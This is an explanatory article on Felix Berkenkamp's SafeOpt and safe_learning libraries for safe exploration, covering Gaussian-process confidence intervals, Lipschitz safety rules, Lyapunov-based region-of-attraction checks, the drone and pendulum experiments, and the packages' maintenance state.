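# SafeOpt and safe_learning: Felix Berkenkamp's open-source libraries for safe exploration

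## What the two libraries are and the ideas they share

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without any trial damaging the machine or its surroundings. Most learning algorithms choose some actions at random so that they eventually try everything, including the best option. A bad action in a video game only forces a restart, but it can destroy a flying robot. A method for safe exploration therefore has to establish that a trial is safe before anyone runs it, using only the outcomes of earlier trials and what the engineer already knows about the machine.

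SafeOpt and safe_learning are open-source Python packages for safe exploration that Felix Berkenkamp published on GitHub while he was a doctoral student at ETH Zurich. SafeOpt tunes a system's parameters, such as the gains of a controller, through a series of experiments, and tries never to run an unsafe setting. safe_learning estimates the states from which a controller is sure to recover, and improves the controller while keeping the system within those states.

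In his thesis *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Berkenkamp (2019) distinguishes two sources of unsafe behaviour in learning systems. The designers may know exactly what counts as safe but not how the machine will respond to their commands. They may also have specified the wrong objective, in which case the system would misbehave even if they understood the machine perfectly. His methods address only the first problem. The user supplies the definition of safety, and neither package can correct a poor one.

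### Where the code comes from

Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause invented the SafeOpt algorithm. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), they tested it on film recommendations and on the choice of electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries. Krause and Angela Schoellig, a roboticist at the University of Toronto, were Berkenkamp's two doctoral advisers. The three of them adapted the algorithm to tune robot controllers and wrote a Python implementation. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), they ran it on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone.

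The package's GitHub page, *SafeOpt*, describes the code as an "adapted version" of the algorithm, although the package also includes the original. The package accompanies two further papers. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the method to several safety constraints at once, and a 2017 paper by Rikky Duivenvoorden and colleagues made it scale to more parameters. The repository dates from 21 July 2015, according to its entry, *SafeOpt*, in the public code index Ecosyste.ms.

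safe_learning followed on 3 November 2017, by the date in Ecosyste.ms' *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. It accompanies a paper that Berkenkamp wrote with Matteo Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause: Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used the code to train a neural-network controller for a simulated pendulum. Both packages carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as the copyright notice stays with it. The licence also disclaims all warranty, so the user bears the risk if a supposedly safe trial wrecks the hardware.

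### Two meanings of safety

In SafeOpt, safety is a property of a whole experiment. The user sets the parameters, runs the machine for a fixed time and reduces the run to a single number. The parameters are safe if the true value of that number, without measurement noise, is at least a safety threshold, named `fmin` in the code. For the drone, the parameters were two gains of the position controller. The drone had five seconds in each experiment to move one metre, and the number combined tracking error with control effort.

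A single score for both quality and safety proved awkward in robotics, because a controller with high gains can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot or require more from the motors than they can deliver. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore separated the two in their 2016 paper. They maximize the performance f(a) of a parameter setting a, subject to any number of constraints g₁(a) ≥ 0, g₂(a) ≥ 0 and so on, each measured separately. One constraint might be on the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle during the run.

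safe_learning applies its test to states. The state of a pendulum is its angle and its angular velocity, and a policy is the rule that turns each state into a control action, here a torque. The region of attraction of a policy is a set of states with two properties: a system that starts in the set never leaves it, and it eventually comes to rest at the target. The pendulum's motor is weak, so beyond a certain angle it cannot hold the pendulum up and the pendulum falls whatever the policy does. A trial in safe_learning consists of one action in one state, and it is permissible only if the next state still lies inside the region. Since the region depends on the policy, a change of policy also changes which states are safe.

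The two tests can give different results for the same machine. Suppose a controller makes the drone sway around its target, with each swing slightly wider than the last. Over five seconds the swings stay small and the score is above the threshold, so the controller is safe by SafeOpt's criterion. If it runs for a minute, though, the drone hits a wall. The controller has no region of attraction, so it fails safe_learning's criterion. A sluggish controller that brings the drone back from any displacement but needs twenty seconds to do it has a large region of attraction, yet its five-second score may still fall below the threshold.

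In the drone paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues allowed for this gap by writing only that controllers above the threshold are "likely to be stable". They reasoned that an unstable system typically scores much worse when the experiment is long enough. The experiment's length therefore affects safety, and the user has to choose it.

SafeOpt needs no model of the machine, but someone has to return the machine to its starting condition before each experiment, and the tuned parameters suit only the task used for tuning. Berkenkamp and colleagues gave these two limits as reasons for the approach behind safe_learning. A policy with a verified region of attraction can run indefinitely. But safe_learning requires a rough model of the machine and measurements of its full state, and the 2017 paper demonstrated the method only in simulation.

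### The Gaussian process and its interval

In both packages, safety depends on an unknown function, and measurements reveal its value only at the points already tried. In SafeOpt, the function maps parameters to performance or to the value of a constraint. In safe_learning, it gives the machine's next state, f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u), where x is the current state, u is the action, h is a known approximate model and g is the unknown error of that model. In the pendulum experiment, h used too small a mass and left out friction.

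Both packages estimate the unknown function with a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model that gives a predicted mean and a standard deviation at every input. A GP treats the function's values at any finite collection of inputs as jointly Gaussian random variables. Its kernel, k(a, a′), is a formula for the covariance between the values at two inputs a and a′, and so determines how much a measurement at one of them reveals about the other. Let y be the list of measured values, K the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tested inputs, **k**(a) the list of kernel values between a new input a and the tested ones, s² the variance of the measurement noise and I the identity matrix. If the mean before any data is zero, the prediction at a is

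μ(a) = **k**(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − **k**(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ **k**(a)

The mean μ(a) is a weighted sum of the measurements, with more weight on those that the kernel relates closely to a. The standard deviation σ(a) shrinks near tested inputs and returns to its original size far from them. The formula for σ(a) does not include the measured values y, so with a fixed kernel, a surprising measurement moves the mean but does not widen the uncertainty. If the kernel assumes too smooth a function, the intervals will be too narrow, and σ will not show the error.

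The packages use these two quantities to form the interval μ(a) ± βσ(a), which they treat as certain enough to contain the true value. The confidence factor β sets how many standard deviations the interval extends on either side of the mean. The adapted form of SafeOpt classifies a setting as safe when the lower end of the interval, μ(a) − βσ(a), is at or above fmin. A setting with a good predicted mean can still fail this test if little is known about it, because its interval is wide.

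In the drone experiment, each gain could range from −0.6 to 0.1. The kernel had a length-scale of 0.05, which encodes the belief that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 can alter performance greatly. Under this kernel, the correlation between performance at two settings is about 0.48 if one gain differs by 0.05, and 0.14 if it differs by 0.1. With β = 2, a threshold of zero and a single noise-free measurement one prior standard deviation above the threshold, the formulas certify only settings within about 0.016 of the tested one. Real measurements are noisy, which makes the first step even smaller. A longer length-scale would allow bigger steps and fewer experiments, but the model would be more likely to be wrong about an untried setting.

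In the theorems behind both methods, β depends on an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, a measure of how complex the function is relative to the kernel. Users rarely know such a bound. The drone and pendulum experiments both set β to 2, a shortcut that later researchers have questioned. The package's default β was 3 in version 0.14, as described in PyPI's *Safe Bayesian optimization*, and is 2 in the later SafeOpt documentation.

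### Bayesian optimization and the Lipschitz constant

Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for finding the maximum of a function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or other resources. These methods fit a model, usually a GP, to the measurements so far, use it to choose the most promising or informative input, measure there and repeat. They often need only a few dozen experiments, which is why roboticists adopted them to tune walking and snake-like robots.

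The weakness of Bayesian optimization on real hardware is that informative inputs tend to be far from anything already tried. Berkenkamp and colleagues pointed out that, in the drone experiment, a standard version would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the uncertainty was greatest, and those gains make the drone unstable. SafeOpt restricts Bayesian optimization to the safe set, which contains the settings that currently pass the interval test. Within that set, it favours settings that could be the best or could reveal more safe ones. safe_learning instead uses the GP to model the machine's motion, and calculates from that model where a policy will recover.

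Both methods have to assume that the unknown function does not jump in order to infer anything about an untried input. The Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how fast the function can change, so the values at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. If a setting has a true performance of 1, the threshold is 0 and L is 5, then every setting within a distance of 0.2 is also safe. The original algorithm of Sui and colleagues extends the safe set by this rule, but uses the lower end of the interval instead of the true value.

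For the drone, Berkenkamp and his co-authors dropped the rule because L was one more quantity for the user to guess, and relied on the GP's intervals alone. They still assumed smoothness, but through the kernel. safe_learning keeps explicit Lipschitz constants because it can check safety only at the points of a grid, so it needs a limit on how much can change between neighboring points.

### Why a safe starting point is necessary

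Neither method can find its own first safe trial. Before any measurement, the drone's GP predicted a mean of zero with the same uncertainty for every setting. The threshold was also zero, so the lower end of every interval was below it and the safe set was empty. SafeOpt's user therefore has to provide at least one setting already known to be safe, and the GP passed to the package must contain its measurement from the start. The drone started with both gains at −0.4, which made it fly badly but stably. The initial setting must also perform above the threshold by some margin. If the threshold equals the initial controller's performance, the algorithm cannot certify any neighbouring setting as safe and cannot start exploring.

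The equivalent in safe_learning is an initial policy that returns the system to rest from some small set of states. An engineer can often design one from the approximate model h, since most models are accurate near the resting point and less accurate further away. The pendulum's initial policy came from the model with the wrong mass and was safe only in a small region.

The starting settings limit what SafeOpt can find. It expands the safe set outward from settings known to be safe, so it may never reach an excellent setting on the far side of an unsafe gap, however many experiments the user runs. Sui and colleagues therefore guaranteed only a result close to the best that can be safely reached from the start. If an engineer knows of two separate safe settings, it helps to supply both.

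### The state of the packages

SafeOpt is available from PyPI, the standard repository for Python packages. According to the package metadata, version 0.14 dates from 15 August 2017 and version 0.15 from 29 August 2017. Version 0.15 was listed as supporting Python 2.7 and 3.5, and depended on the GP library GPy and the usual numerical packages. The current version, 0.16, probably dates from around spring 2020, since its upload record lists packaging tools from that time.

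The GitHub page has a warning that the package is "no longer actively maintained" and an invitation to send in fixes. PyPI's *SafeOpt* page has no such warning, so someone who installs the package from there could easily miss it. Nothing suggests that development resumed in 2026. PyPI still listed 0.16 as the latest release in November, and OpenTrain, a site that compiles information on research code, found in August that the repository was last changed on 14 November 2022.

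safe_learning is harder to run. uithub's copy of the repository shows a version number of 0.0.1, an "alpha" label and a documentation page whose introduction consists of the word "TODO". The authors tested it on Python 2.7 and 3.5. It requires TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, in a version between 1.6 and 1.12, and exactly version 0.4.0 of GPflow, a GP library built on TensorFlow. That version of GPflow is not on PyPI, and the installation instructions fetch it with an option that pip, Python's installer, dropped in version 19. A user therefore has to install an old pip before installing anything else.

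As of April 2025, the last recorded change to safe_learning was from 8 February 2022, though the code may have changed since then. Berkenkamp has moved to industry. Bosch's *Our People* page lists him as a research scientist, with safe exploration still among his research fields.

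## How SafeOpt and SafeOptSwarm choose the next experiment

SafeOpt chooses the settings to try, and the user runs the machine. The user first passes the `SafeOpt` class a list of candidate settings, the safety threshold and a GP with the initial safe measurement. For each experiment, the user then calls `optimize()` to get the next setting, runs the machine with it, scores the run and enters the score through `add_new_data_point()`.

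### One pass of the loop

A call to `optimize()` starts by computing the two ends of the GP's interval for every candidate a:

l(a) = μ(a) − βσ(a)

u(a) = μ(a) + βσ(a)

The safe set S consists of the candidates with l(a) ≥ fmin. SafeOpt considers only the maximizers and expanders in S. Berkenkamp and colleagues rejected testing the most uncertain member of S each time because that uses experiments to learn the whole function, including settings that are clearly mediocre.

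A maximizer is a safe setting that could still turn out to be the best one:

M = {a in S : u(a) ≥ the largest l(a′) of any a′ in S}

Suppose one safe setting has an interval from 3 to 4. A setting with an interval from 1 to 2.5 cannot beat it and drops out of M, but one with an interval from 1 to 5 stays because its true value may be as high as 5.

An expander is a safe setting whose measurement could show further settings to be safe. To check whether a setting a is an expander, the library adds an imaginary, noise-free measurement to the GP at a, with the value u(a), the best result that the interval allows. It then recomputes the lower ends of the intervals for all candidates outside S. If at least one of them now reaches fmin, a is an expander and belongs to the set G. The library then deletes the imaginary measurement, so it affects only the choice among settings already in S, and new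 settings can enter S only through real data.

The next experiment is the member of M or G with the widest interval:

a_next = argmax of u(a) − l(a) over M ∪ G

The expander test is slow because every imaginary measurement requires a new matrix inversion. Berkenkamp and colleagues skip most of this work by testing only safe settings whose intervals are wider than every maximizer's, since no other expander could affect the choice. The code starts with the widest interval and stops at the first expander. In the drone experiments, a regular laptop needed much less than a second for each choice.

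After the user enters the new score, the next call to `optimize()` starts from new intervals. A good score raises the lower ends of the intervals for neighbouring settings and usually enlarges S. Settings can drop out of S after a disappointing score because the practical version of the algorithm uses only the latest intervals. The version in the 2016 proofs prevents this by keeping only the overlap of each new interval with all the earlier ones.

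At any point, `get_maximum()` returns the safe setting with the highest lower end l(a), and so the best guaranteed performance. A setting with a higher predicted mean can have a lower l(a) if its interval is wide. SafeOpt's documentation warns that this call uses the stored intervals, so after adding data the user must first run `update_confidence_intervals()`. Otherwise, the recommendation ignores the result of the last experiment.

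The loop has no fixed end, and the user stops it when the remaining intervals are narrow enough. An optional argument, `threshold`, which is unrelated to the safety threshold, makes the library ignore expanders whose intervals are already narrower than its value. The value suggested on PyPI is the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

### The Lipschitz rule and the library's default

Written as a formula, the original algorithm's Lipschitz rule makes an untried setting a′ safe if some setting a that is already safe satisfies

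l(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ fmin

where ‖a − a′‖ is the distance between the two settings. The expander test is the same inequality with u(a) in place of l(a). The user has to know L as well as the kernel and β. If L is too low, the algorithm may run unsafe settings, and if it is too high, the safe set grows slowly or not at all.

By default, the library sets `lipschitz=None` and uses the GP alone, as in the loop above. The user then sets only the kernel's variance and length-scale, which Berkenkamp and colleagues found easier to specify than L. They fixed both values before the first flight, although GP users commonly fit them to the data. In Bayesian optimization, the model determines where measurements are taken, and fitting it to those measurements can produce confidence intervals that don't contain the true function.

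SafeOpt's documentation says that the constant a user supplies through the `lipschitz` option determines both the safe set and the expanders, but PyPI's description of version 0.14 mentions only the expanders. Anyone who needs the original safety rule should check the source code before relying on the option.

The default GP-only rule also has a weaker theoretical guarantee. For the Lipschitz rule, Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never runs an unsafe setting and, after finitely many experiments, comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. For the GP-only rule, they proved only safety and wrote that full exploration is difficult to prove.

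Both results require the confidence factor

β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here B is the upper bound on the RKHS norm, s is the noise level, and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided about the function. Since γ grows with the number of measurements, β has to grow too. Berkenkamp and colleagues thought this formula might be too conservative for experiments and suggested using a constant β instead. They say that a constant β roughly limits the probability of failure in each experiment, not over the whole series. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* points out that heuristics of this kind invalidate the safety guarantee.

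### The documentation's example, worked through

The example in SafeOpt's documentation has one parameter x and 100 evenly spaced candidates between −1 and 1. The GP has one measurement, a performance of 1 at x = 0, and the safety threshold is 0. The code doesn't specify a kernel, so GPy uses its default, a squared-exponential kernel with variance 1 and length-scale 1. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the algebra below omits it.

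The kernel value between x and the tested point is c = exp(−x²/2). With one noise-free measurement of 1, the GP formulas reduce to

μ(x) = c and σ(x) = √(1 − c²)

A candidate is safe if c − β√(1 − c²) ≥ 0. Moving the second term to the right and squaring both sides gives c² ≥ β²/(1 + β²). Since c² = exp(−x²), this is the same as

|x| ≤ √ln(1 + 1/β²)

With β = 2, the limit is √ln(1.25), or about 0.47, and 46 of the 100 candidates are safe. With β = 3, as in version 0.14, the limit is about 0.32, and 32 are safe.

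The next trial lies at the edge of this region. With β = 2, the outermost safe candidates are at about ±0.45, where the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the interval runs from 0.04 to 1.77. The highest lower end, close to x = 0, is about 0.97. Every safe candidate has an upper end above that, so all 46 are maximizers and SafeOpt picks the one with the widest interval. The width increases with distance from the measurement, and the two outermost candidates tie for the widest.

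In the documentation, the second trial also scores 1. If that trial was at 0.45, the safe set grows from 46 candidates to 80 and now extends from about −0.61 to 1, the end of the range. The widest interval is at the left edge, so the third trial would be near −0.60.

These steps are safe only if the kernel is right. Suppose the true performance is 1 − 5x², which equals 1 at x = 0, as in the example. At 0.45 it is slightly below zero, so the second trial would be unsafe. With β = 3, the second trial would be at 0.31, where the performance is about 0.5. A length-scale of 0.5 would also have prevented the failure, because it halves the limit to 0.24. The Lipschitz rule would be even more cautious. The slope of this function reaches 10 at the ends of the range, so a user who knew the correct L would certify only settings within about 0.1 of the start.

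### Thirty flights with one score

The first drone experiment used this loop to tune two gains, one multiplying the drone's position error and the other its velocity. Berkenkamp and colleagues divided the range of the two gains into 10,000 combinations, and deliberately included positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. They measured performance relative to 95% of the initial controller's cost, so the threshold of zero was meant to exclude controllers much worse than the initial one. The formula as printed gives the initial controller a score slightly below zero, so the signs are worth checking when reproducing the experiment.

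With β = 2, the algorithm chose 30 flights, and none scored below the threshold. The first three tested gains close to each other and to the initial gains, because the GP first had to establish the safe region. The next flights tested gains that were further apart and enlarged the region, and the last ones clustered around the best gains. The optimized controller moved the drone to its target quickly and smoothly. Berkenkamp and colleagues showed this improvement as flight paths, not as a percentage.

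Thirty flights without a failure are encouraging, but they come from one run on one machine. If each flight had an independent 5% chance of failing, all 30 would still succeed about one time in five.

### A crash, and separate safety constraints

During the 2016 experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues switched to a nonlinear controller with two other parameters: a time constant, which sets how quickly the drone corrects an error, and a damping ratio, which limits oscillation. They scored each flight by the drone's average distance from the target position and at first used this score as the only safety constraint. Faster movement improved the score, so the algorithm classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe, down from 0.9 at the start. Such aggressive control amplifies measurement noise, and the team ended the experiment after the first serious crash.

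The GP may have predicted the score correctly, in which case no value of β would have helped. The team therefore added a second measurement, the drone's highest angular velocity during the flight, and required it to stay at or below 0.5 radians per second. The manoeuvre is difficult to fly below 0.4, so the algorithm had little room below the limit. With this constraint, it stopped enlarging the safe set before reaching the dangerous region. It improved performance through higher damping ratios, which allowed slightly faster corrections within the limit.

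In the library, the user passes a list of GPs instead of a single GP. The first models performance and each of the others models a constraint. `fmin` becomes a list of thresholds in the same order. A setting is safe only if the lower end of every constraint's interval reaches its threshold. If the threshold for performance is set to `None`, the algorithm may try settings that perform poorly as long as they satisfy the other constraints.

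When there are several functions, the algorithm chooses the setting with the widest interval for any of them. Because the functions can have different units, such as metres for an error and radians per second for an angular velocity, the algorithm first divides each width by a typical size for that function. The `scaling` argument sets these sizes, which the library calculates from the kernel by default. The GPs in the list are independent, so a measurement of angular velocity does not affect the prediction of tracking error, although the theory in the 2016 paper allows for correlations between functions.

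### Context variables

Some conditions affect the outcome of an experiment but are not open to tuning, such as the battery level or the task. Berkenkamp and colleagues call them contexts. The GP treats a context z as an additional input, with a kernel that is the product of one kernel for the parameters and one for the contexts:

k((a, z), (a′, z′)) = k_a(a, a′) · k_z(z, z′)

Two experiments are closely related under this kernel only if both their parameters and their contexts are similar. When the user calls `optimize()` with the current context, the algorithm holds z fixed and searches only over a. It can use measurements from other contexts, so it may identify some safe parameters before anyone has run an experiment in the current one.

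The team demonstrated this with a circular flight of 1 metre radius. They first tuned the nonlinear controller at a speed of 1 metre per second, with a limit of 0.2 metres on the average tracking error and the same limit on angular velocity as before. With the initial controller, the vehicle lagged behind the moving target and flew too small a circle. With the optimized one, it followed the target much more closely, and all the settings tried were safe.

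They then made speed the context. At each step they chose the highest speed with a setting that was already safe according to the GP, and continued tuning there. They reached 1.8 metres per second without violating a constraint. Any higher speed would have exceeded the limit on tracking error. The best settings also changed with speed. Aggressive corrections worked well at low speed but became unsafe at high speed, where the motors reached their limits.

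The guarantee for contexts also requires every context to have at least one setting already known to be safe. If the battery drops to a level for which S is empty, the algorithm has to stop and request an expert's input. The user also has to measure the context and include it in the GP. If conditions change in a way the GP does not represent, old measurements can make a setting look safe when it no longer is. *Event-triggered safe Bayesian optimization on quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2024) addresses this problem.

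### SafeOptSwarm and the limits of a grid

The `SafeOpt` class evaluates the GP at every candidate on its list. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 candidates and six give a trillion. SafeOpt's *API Documentation* calls the class "very inefficient" for large problems, and *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) is also motivated by the computation needed to search a discretized space.

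A coarser grid would not solve this, because safe steps are small. In the one-parameter example with β = 3, the GP certifies only parameters within 0.32 of zero as safe. If the grid had only four candidates, at ±1 and ±0.33, none of them would fall in that region and the algorithm could not start.

`SafeOptSwarm`, based on the 2017 work by Duivenvoorden and colleagues, searches a continuous parameter space instead of a grid. The user gives only a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. The class searches between these bounds by particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of points, called particles, through the space. Each particle is drawn towards the best point it has found and the best point the group has found. This search runs on the GP model and requires no experiments.

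SafeOptSwarm runs three particle swarms, each with 20 particles by default. One searches for an expander, a setting that could enlarge the safe set. Another searches for a maximizer, the setting within the safe set with the highest potential performance. The third finds the setting with the highest lower confidence bound on performance, which is the current estimate of the optimum. SafeOptSwarm then proposes the expander or the maximizer, whichever is more uncertain.

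Unlike `SafeOpt`, `SafeOptSwarm` supports neither a Lipschitz constant nor contexts, according to the library's documentation, although its `add_new_data_point()` method still lists a `context` argument. Its rule for setting the particles' speed works well only with stationary kernels, which assume that the function varies equally fast everywhere.

SafeOptSwarm also has a weaker theoretical guarantee. The 2016 proofs apply to a finite list of candidates, all of which the algorithm checks. Twenty particles can miss a narrow region that contains the best setting or the only expander, and the search may then stop improving too early. This makes the result worse but not unsafe, because a proposed setting must still pass the GP's interval test. Berkenkamp and colleagues call the swarm method a heuristic extension. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional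 Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) presents its algorithm, which searches along one line at a time, as the first safe method with theoretical guarantees for high-dimensional problems.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) compared the swarm method with several other safe methods on artificial functions of two, six and ten parameters, starting from random safe points. Each run had 150 or 200 trials, and none of the safe methods violated the thresholds. The line-search methods of Kirschner and colleagues improved slowly within so few trials, so their stronger guarantee can require many additional experiments.

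## How safe_learning certifies and enlarges a region of attraction

SafeOpt evaluates a setting by the outcome of whole experiments. safe_learning has to determine whether the system will eventually return to rest from a GP that predicts only one step ahead. It uses a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory that reduces the question to a test of single steps. Simulating hundreds of steps would be unreliable because the model's errors would accumulate.

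### Why a single step is enough

A Lyapunov function v assigns a number to every state. The number is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, the total energy is often a good candidate. The level set V(c) contains all states with v(x) ≤ c, like the part of a bowl below a certain height. Suppose that, under a policy π, the value of v falls in one step from every state in V(c) except the rest point:

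v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

Then V(c) is a region of attraction. A system that starts in V(c) has a value of at most c. Its next value is lower, so the next state is also in V(c), and so is every later state. The value cannot level off at a positive number a. Because v and the dynamics are continuous, there is a smallest fall among all states with values between a and c, and enough falls of at least that size would take the value below a. The value therefore approaches zero, and the state approaches the rest point.

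The value of v must decrease at every state in the level set, because a decrease at one state doesn't show that the system will stay inside. Let v(x) = x², and suppose the system moves from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 1.2. The value decreases in the first step, but the second step takes the system out of the smallest level set that contains 0.9. Every level set that contains 0.9 also contains 0.6, where the value increases, so the test correctly rejects them all.

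### The check on a grid

A computer cannot test infinitely many states, and it does not know the true next state f(x, π(x)). The package deals with both problems by making the test stricter. At each point x of a grid, it computes an upper bound on the next value of v from the GP:

u(x) = v(μ(x, π(x))) + L_v β σ(x, π(x))

Here μ is the predicted next state, L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v, and σ is the sum of the standard deviations for all the components of the state. For a pendulum, the uncertainty about the next angle and the uncertainty about the next angular velocity add up. The grid point passes if

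u(x) < v(x) − L_v (L + 1) τ

where τ is the discretization constant, the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the system under the policy.

The margin on the right covers the states between grid points. The value at a state within τ of a grid point can differ from the grid point's value by up to L_v τ. The next states from these two points can be up to Lτ apart, so their values can differ by up to L_v L τ. The margin is the sum of these two maximum differences. If the value falls by more than the margin in one step from the grid point, it also falls in one step from every state within τ.

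L depends on the policy as well as the machine. In the 2017 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues write it as L_f (L_π + 1), where L_f is the constant of the dynamics and L_π that of the policy. A policy that reacts sharply to small changes in the state therefore needs a larger margin or a finer grid. According to the documentation page for safe_learning's *Lyapunov*, users should enter the combined constant, "including the policy!" Leaving out the policy makes the margin too small. If L_f = 1 and L_π = 5, for example, L is 6, and entering 1 would reduce the margin to two sevenths of the required size.

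A unit test in uithub's copy of the repository applies the rule to a grid of three points, −1, 0 and 1. The next state is 0.9x and v(x) = x², so v falls by 0.19 from either outer point. With the test's arbitrary constants and τ = 0.5, the margin is 0.21, which is larger than the fall, so the code must reject both points. With τ = 0, it must accept them.

### A worked example

Consider a system on the interval from −1 to 1 whose next state is 0.5x, again with v(x) = x². The slope of v is at most 2 on this interval, so L_v = 2, and L = 0.5. With τ = 0.01, the margin is 2 × 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.03. If the model is exact, a grid point passes when

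0.25x² < x² − 0.03

which is true only for |x| above 0.2. The system halves its distance from the rest point at every step, from any starting point, yet the check fails for every state within 0.2 of it. The reason is that v is already close to zero there and cannot fall by a further 0.03.

If the next state is known only to within 0.05, the upper bound rises by L_v × 0.05 = 0.1. The condition becomes 0.75x² > 0.13, which only states with |x| above about 0.42 satisfy.

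States around the rest point fail the check, and every level set contains them, so the check alone would certify nothing. The user must therefore supply an initial safe set, a list of states from which the system is already known to recover. Suppose an engineer knows this for |x| up to 0.3. With a model error of 0.05, the certified region also ends at 0.3. The states beyond 0.42 pass the check, but any level set that includes them also includes the failing states between 0.3 and 0.42. Once measurements have reduced the error below about 0.019, all the failing states lie inside the initial set, and the whole interval is certified at once.

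The other way to shrink the failing zone is to use a finer grid. With an exact model, reducing τ to 0.0025 lowers the zone's limit from 0.2 to 0.1. With an error of 0.05, the same refinement lowers the limit only from 0.42 to 0.38 and takes four times the computation, so in that case it is better to collect data first.

Local Lipschitz constants also help. The slope of x² is small near zero, so a margin based on the slope around each grid point would reduce the limit for an exact model from 0.2 to about 0.05. The package accepts local constants, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used them for v in their pendulum experiment because these greatly speed up exploration.

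The package does not verify the initial set. In one of the example notebooks, no state passes the check before the first measurement, and the user declares all states with |x| < 0.2 safe. By default, `update_safe_set()` rechecks every state except these after a change. The initial set contains only states, without the actions that made them safe, so if learning changes the policy near the rest point, the old evidence may no longer apply. The user would have to check this separately.

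### The learning loop

Berkenkamp and colleagues build their Algorithm 1 around this check. The package has no single command that runs the algorithm's loop, so the user assembles it from the `Lyapunov` class, the `PolicyIteration` class and the function `get_safe_sample`. Each round of the loop has four steps.

1. **Update the policy.** `PolicyIteration` adjusts the policy by gradient descent to reduce its long-term cost, with a penalty for failing the safety check.
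2. **Find the largest certified level set.** `update_safe_set()` in the `Lyapunov` class checks the grid under the new policy and finds the largest c for which every grid point in V(c) passes or belongs to the initial set.
3. **Choose an experiment.** `get_safe_sample` looks for the state and action with the most uncertain outcome, among those that keep the system inside V(c).
4. **Measure.** The user drives the system to that state, applies the action and enters the result with `add_data_point()`. The GP becomes more certain, and the next round begins.

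For each state, the first step minimizes

r(x, π(x)) + γ J(μ(x, π(x))) + λ (u(x) − v(x) + L_v (L + 1) τ)

The first term is the immediate cost and the second is the predicted later cost, discounted by a factor γ. The bracket is positive when the state fails the safety check, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Because L includes the policy's Lipschitz constant, the bracket also discourages policies whose actions change abruptly between nearby states. The penalty doesn't guarantee that every state passes, so the second step certifies the new policy from scratch. If the certified region has shrunk, the user can go back to the previous policy.

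The third step uses a weaker condition than the grid check. An experimental action may increase v as long as the upper bound on its next value is at most c. In the worked example with c = 1, an action that moves the system from 0.9 to 0.95, give or take 0.02, is allowed. The value of v may rise from 0.81 to as much as 0.94, but the system is still in the region, and the certified policy can bring it back. This condition lets the algorithm try actions that the current policy would never choose.

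The loop also needs a Lyapunov function, for which Berkenkamp and colleagues use the policy's long-term cost J, which reinforcement learning computes anyway. Without discounting, J at the current state equals the immediate cost plus J at the next state. The immediate cost is positive away from the rest point, so J falls at every step. The pendulum notebook uses a discount factor of 0.98, and J then falls only where the immediate cost is more than 2% of J. The notebook also computes J from the GP's mean prediction, which may be wrong. An unsuitable J makes the certified region smaller but not unsafe, because the grid check is applied to whatever function is used.

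### The simulated pendulum

The experiment in the 2017 paper balances a pendulum upright. According to the notebook in uithub's copy, the torque limit equals the torque gravity exerts at 30 degrees. The prior model has a mass of 0.1 and no friction, while the true pendulum has a mass of 0.15 and a friction coefficient of 0.1. The initial policy therefore applies too little torque.

The learned policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The notebook first trains it for 3,000 gradient steps on the wrong model. It then runs five rounds, each with ten measurements and 200 further gradient steps. Each call to `get_safe_sample` draws 1,000 random states and considers only actions that differ from the current policy's choice by at most 2% of the torque limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues restricted the actions because gradient descent changes the policy only slightly, so data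 about very different actions would rarely enlarge the region.

After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than the initial one and lay entirely inside the true region of attraction, which can be computed in simulation. The new policy brought the pendulum upright far better than the old one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. Berkenkamp and colleagues show these results in plots and report no percentages or repeated runs.

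In the notebook, the algorithm has advantages it would lack on a real machine. The kernel's variances are set from the difference between the true pendulum and the wrong model, and the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics also comes from the true pendulum. The notebook also evaluates the simulator directly at each chosen state. On hardware, the controller would have to steer the pendulum to that state without leaving the region, and some states may be unreachable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the certification and learning steps work together when the assumptions are right, but much weaker evidence that an engineer could choose the kernel and constants for an unfamiliar machine.

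### What the practical version gives up

The strongest theorem in the 2017 paper gives three guarantees that hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. The certified region always lies inside the true one, no chosen measurement takes the system out of it, and after finitely many measurements the algorithm has explored at least as much as an idealized algorithm would. The idealized algorithm starts from the same safe set, is given the Lipschitz constants and can learn the next value of v to within a fixed error wherever it is safe to measure.

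The third part does not apply to Algorithm 1. As with SafeOpt, the proof covers a version that uses Lipschitz constants and overlapping intervals, while the practical algorithm uses only the latest GP intervals. Berkenkamp and colleagues say they gave up the exploration guarantee for a more practical method, so the region may stop growing earlier than necessary.

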